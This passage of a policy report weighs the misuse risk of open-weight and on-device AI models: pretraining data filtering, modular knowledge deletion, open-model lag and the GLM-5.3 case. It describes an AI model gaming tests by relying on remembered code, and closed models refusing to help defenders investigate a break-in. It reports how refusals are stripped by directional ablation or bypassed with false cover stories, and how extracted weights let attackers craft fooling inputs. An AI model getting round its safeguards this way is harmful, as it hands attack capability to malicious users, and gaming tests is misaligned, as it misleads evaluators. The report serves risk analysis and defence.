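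The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This is good evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden in the filtered models.

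O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught the models to recognise plausible answers.

### How later studies changed the picture

Studies published in 2026 confirm that filtering can remove knowledge selectively, and several found that it works better on larger models. Their findings differ more on how hard the removal is to reverse.

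In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a useful test of dangerous abilities. They filtered individual tokens, so a history article could lose a passage about a disease and keep the rest. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computation.

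Leaving knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model need not stop it from learning to refuse requests about that subject. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so developers can use both filtering and refusal training.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost only $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in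 *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

Filtering looks even weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments. After they fine-tuned a filtered model with 1 billion parameters on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Even with the extra suppression in DETER, 2.09 million tokens were enough, far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. However, the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while exam questions require more specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's smaller token counts probably exaggerate how quickly useful knowledge returns.

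AI companies have had mixed results from filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in an experiment, which reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss (Fortune, 2025), but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective.

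### Putting the knowledge where developers can delete it

A model can learn from dangerous documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues leave dangerous documents in the training data but reserve a small part of the network for what the model learns from them. When a document is labelled dangerous, training changes only the reserved weights. For documents labelled safe, training turns the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Before release, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

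Dangerous documents without labels can still change any part of the network, but in practice they mostly change the reserved part, which already handles their subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model from which they removed biology knowledge. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

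In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a separate module for each sensitive subject. A company could train one model, keep the virology module for approved laboratories and delete it from the version for phones. When half the training labels were missing, a model with its modules deleted was about as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data was about as good as one 85% of the way through. Anthropic says it has not used the method in its Claude models or tested it on a model as large as the most advanced ones.

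These methods have to be in place from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead move dangerous knowledge within a finished model that is already divided into experts. They copy the experts that dangerous texts use most, train the copies on those texts and train the originals on general text. They then delete the copies and apply light RMU to the remaining model. In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, this reduced the score on dangerous biology from 83.2% to 32.4% and the score on general academic questions from 82.4% to 77.2%.

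After further training on harmless instructions, the biology score was only 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. However, the researchers had kept the copied experts attached during this training and deleted them afterwards, and a user who downloads the model doesn't have those experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the model without them, the score rose to 63.0%, even though the training data was harmless. This result is more relevant to a model on a user's device, and it suggests that much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the network.

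### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the prompt or in search results. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions along with summaries of scientific papers that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries.

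They reply that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. Their test supports this only in part, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary. A more capable model might explain a paper that its user could not understand alone, and the test did not measure that kind of help.

An attacker can also fine-tune the model to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much, but point out that WMDP's data and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The text alone would cost less, and some of it comes from scientific papers. Even so, the attacker has to find suitable text, which directional ablation doesn't require.

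### Harms that draw on general skills

Filtering suits subjects that depend on precise facts found in relatively few documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole areas of science, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A model can put insults together from ordinary language, without specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, even after safety training.

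Images present a similar problem. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained image generators on nearly 8 million images and tested them mainly with prompts designed to produce unsafe images. Without filtering, 20.6% of the generated images were unsafe. Removing every training image that a safety classifier flagged reduced this to 16.6%, and removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged reduced it to 13.6%. The researchers suspect that the generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe image.

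Hacking is harder to classify because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, the model's score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later training raised it to 69.9%. Their Qwen model lost only 2.6 points. A model that programs well may also be able to write harmful code without specialist knowledge, even if it scores low on cybersecurity questions.

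### When filtering suits a device

A model that proofreads messages or summarises notifications has little use for detailed virology, so its developer can filter the training data broadly and accept the loss of some harmless text. The model could still summarise a medical letter, because it can use facts in the prompt.

A health assistant would lose more from filtering. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general academic questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in the overall score. Filtering may make less difference to a small model, which learns less about specialised subjects even without filtering.

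The developer must decide on filtering before pretraining, and correcting a mistake may mean starting again, which is less of a burden for a small model than for a large one. A developer may also be able to start from a large model that has already learned the dangerous material. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers applied unlearning to one model and then trained a new model to imitate it. The new model did as well as one trained only on harmless data.

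An app developer who fine-tunes a public base model must rely on whatever filtering the model's creator did, and may struggle to find out what that was. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

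## What an unguarded device-sized model adds to the risk

A model that knows something dangerous and no longer refuses to explain it may still add little to the risk, because the person asking might get the same help elsewhere. The fourth premise, that the modified model adds a danger that was not already available, therefore depends on a comparison. Added risk, or marginal risk, is the difference the model makes to the harm people could do:

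added risk = harm(existing resources + model) − harm(existing resources)

Existing resources such as search engines, other AI models and ordinary software tools can already do a lot. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew attention in 2026 for finding flaws in software, but Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. Counting every flaw a model finds therefore overstates what it adds. A model can still add risk by making the work cheaper or putting it within reach of less skilled people.

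The added risk also depends on the user. A criminal group that rents servers gains nothing from a phone model weaker than the one it already uses, but someone who has only a phone might.

### Phones, graphics cards and racks of servers

Phones can run open-weight models of about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or up to 27 billion with extreme compression. A top gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 GB of memory, enough to hold roughly 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each with some left over to run the model.

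The strongest open-weight models are far larger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in August 2026, builds on a base model of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At 4 bits each, its weights would take up 350 GB, which would fill 11 of those graphics cards and is nearly 60 times the 6 GB that an iPhone leaves for a single app. People without such hardware can rent it, so the largest model a person can use is often much larger than the largest they can run at home.

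### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders who might notice an attack.

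The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model on both hacking and general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI, while Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability. In December, AISI (2026) compared a newer Chinese model with a closed one from June on three new simulated networks, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

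| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

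These figures vary partly because the researchers measure the lag up to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model. The figures also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the shorter lags probably understate how far behind open-weight models are.

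A steady lag can also hide a sudden change in what people can do. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% in CAISI's results, ahead of GLM-5.2, because the test also counts partial progress. A month later GLM-5.3 was building complete, working exploits.

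The lag is the time defenders have to fix their systems before a hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. It doesn't measure added risk, because most criminals can't use the best closed models with the safeguards off. It is better to compare a new open-weight model with the ones criminals can already use.

### How far consumer hardware trails

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use might be longer. The estimate is more than a year old and covers general ability, not hacking.

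In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of February 2026, so if the forecast is right, a home computer would reach that level nearly two years after they did. This is one speaker's guess, but it fits Epoch AI's warning that its own figure may be too short.

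Phones presumably trail further because they have less memory. Compression may narrow the difference, since Bonsai 27B fits a model sized for a gaming card onto an iPhone. But it runs there at 11 tokens per second, which is tolerable for a conversation but would be slow for an attack that needs millions of tokens, because each million would take about 25 hours.

### The GLM-5.3 case

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself, and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. They added that the same abilities could help defenders.

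According to the blogger Jeroen Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

Anthropic's researchers then removed GLM-5.3's refusals by directional ablation. The original model had refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited one refused 2 to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400, though the researchers estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. Both figures are far above the $5 that Arditi and colleagues reported for a 70-billion-parameter model, and GLM-5.3's size explains only part of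 the difference. But most users would pay nothing, because other people posted modified copies within days of the release.

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests and did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The 64% came from a false cover story, which anyone can also try on a model that runs on a company's server. The 100% came from editing the weights, which Claude's users can't do without access to them. Only the 64% shows that GLM-5.3's refusals were weak in themselves, because editing the weights would probably have had a high success rate on any open-weight model.

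Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, as Vonk notes, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. When the security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios, it refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test of finding flaws, however, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so scores on well-known software may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on unfamiliar programs.

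An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to measuring added risk. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A skilled person could already do this, but a model that does it alone for about $1,000 lets more people do it and leaves users less time to install updates.

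There is little public evidence so far of harm from GLM-5.3. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time and attackers seldom disclose their tools.

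GLM-5.3 is good evidence of what happens when a developer distributes a capable model's weights. People who downloaded it soon shared modified copies, and Anthropic's edit removed most of the refusals without hurting performance on science questions. Removing refusals from a phone model should be even cheaper. The hacking results don't apply to phone models, because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware and even Bonsai, a phone model with 27 billion parameters, has less than a twentieth as many. Anthropic also tested a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. Strong hacking ability is therefore spreading to smaller models, although a model much smaller than GLM-5.3 can still be too large for a phone.

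### If someone extracts a closed phone model

Suppose a company ships a closed model on its phones, and a free open-weight model of the same size is equally capable. Someone extracts the closed model, removes its refusals and posts it online. Suppose also that each model, without its refusals, can help a person complete 20 out of 100 harmful tasks.

If both models succeed at the same 20 tasks, extracting the closed one adds nothing to what people can already do. Anyone who would download it could already download a modified copy of the open one, and thousands of modified models are available. But two models with the same score may succeed at different tasks. If the closed model learned something the open one didn't, it might help with three tasks that the open one fails, and the extraction would add those three.

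Extracting a model can also endanger people who use the original product. With a copy of the weights, an attacker can calculate inputs that fool the same model on other people's phones. Researchers have calculated such pictures for Google's SafetyCore. A free open-weight model of equal ability would not help, because the attacker needs that particular model or a closely related one.

Extraction of the weights also harms the developer, because a competitor can copy its work and the developer can no longer correct or withdraw every copy. If a copy produces something harmful, news reports may name the developer. The model's general ability has little resale value when an equivalent is free, so the main commercial loss is what distinguishes the closed model, such as its tuning for particular features or the work of compressing it. A company may therefore have good commercial reasons to protect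 weights even if the protection does almost nothing to prevent misuse.

Now suppose the closed model can help with 35 tasks, including the 20 that the open phone model can help with, and a much larger open-weight model on rented servers can help with 60, including all 35.

| What the person could already use | Tasks before | Tasks after the extraction | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 5 | 35 | 30 |
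| The open phone model | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| The open model on servers | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The extraction now matters, but only to people who can't or won't use the servers, perhaps because they lack the money or a connection, or don't want a rental company to have records of what they did. The top row exaggerates the danger because its baseline is search engines alone. Hardly anyone who can install an extracted model is limited to those, since installing the open model is no harder. The 15 extra tasks also stop counting as added risk once an open phone model can do them.

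The current situation seems closer to the first case. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses at most 4 billion at a time, while Bonsai, which anyone can download, has 27 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, so comparing the two models directly on harmful tasks could change this judgement.

### Permanent copies and changing baselines

Some object to judging a release by its added risk because the estimate may go out of date while the weights remain available. AISI says releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

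A model can become more useful after release, even though its original weights never change, as people find better ways to instruct it, fine-tune it on new material and connect it to other software. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A developer who finds that a model adds a small risk on release day should therefore expect that risk to grow unless a stronger model overtakes the developer's own.

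Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model helps with two more harmful tasks than the last. Compared with the models already available, each release adds only two tasks, but together they add 20. Comparing each model with the world before any of them existed would reveal that total. It would also count 18 tasks that people could already do against the tenth company, even though stopping its release would prevent only the last two. This comparison suits a government deciding about a whole industry, but a developer deciding about one model is better served by comparing it with the models already available.

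People who defend local and open models argue that a small added risk has to be weighed against real benefits. A model on the user's own device can keep requests private and work without a connection. AISI adds that people can adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and that the provider can't change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also needs access to the weights. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power.

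Guardrails can also hinder defenders. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems, leading American models refused to help, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. That example supports open weights on servers more than models on phones. The benefits on phones are more modest but much more common. Vonk, who found the GLM-5.3 results troubling, still runs dictation and image generation on his own machine because they are narrow tasks and his data stays with him.

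Nobody can recall released weights, which matters most for the first freely available model with a dangerous ability, because most people had no substitute before it. At present, that model would probably run on servers. A weaker phone model can't be recalled either, but it adds less risk as stronger open-weight models appear. If phones eventually run models as capable as GLM-5.3, the ability itself will no longer be new, but people could use it without renting servers from a company that could notice the misuse and close their account.
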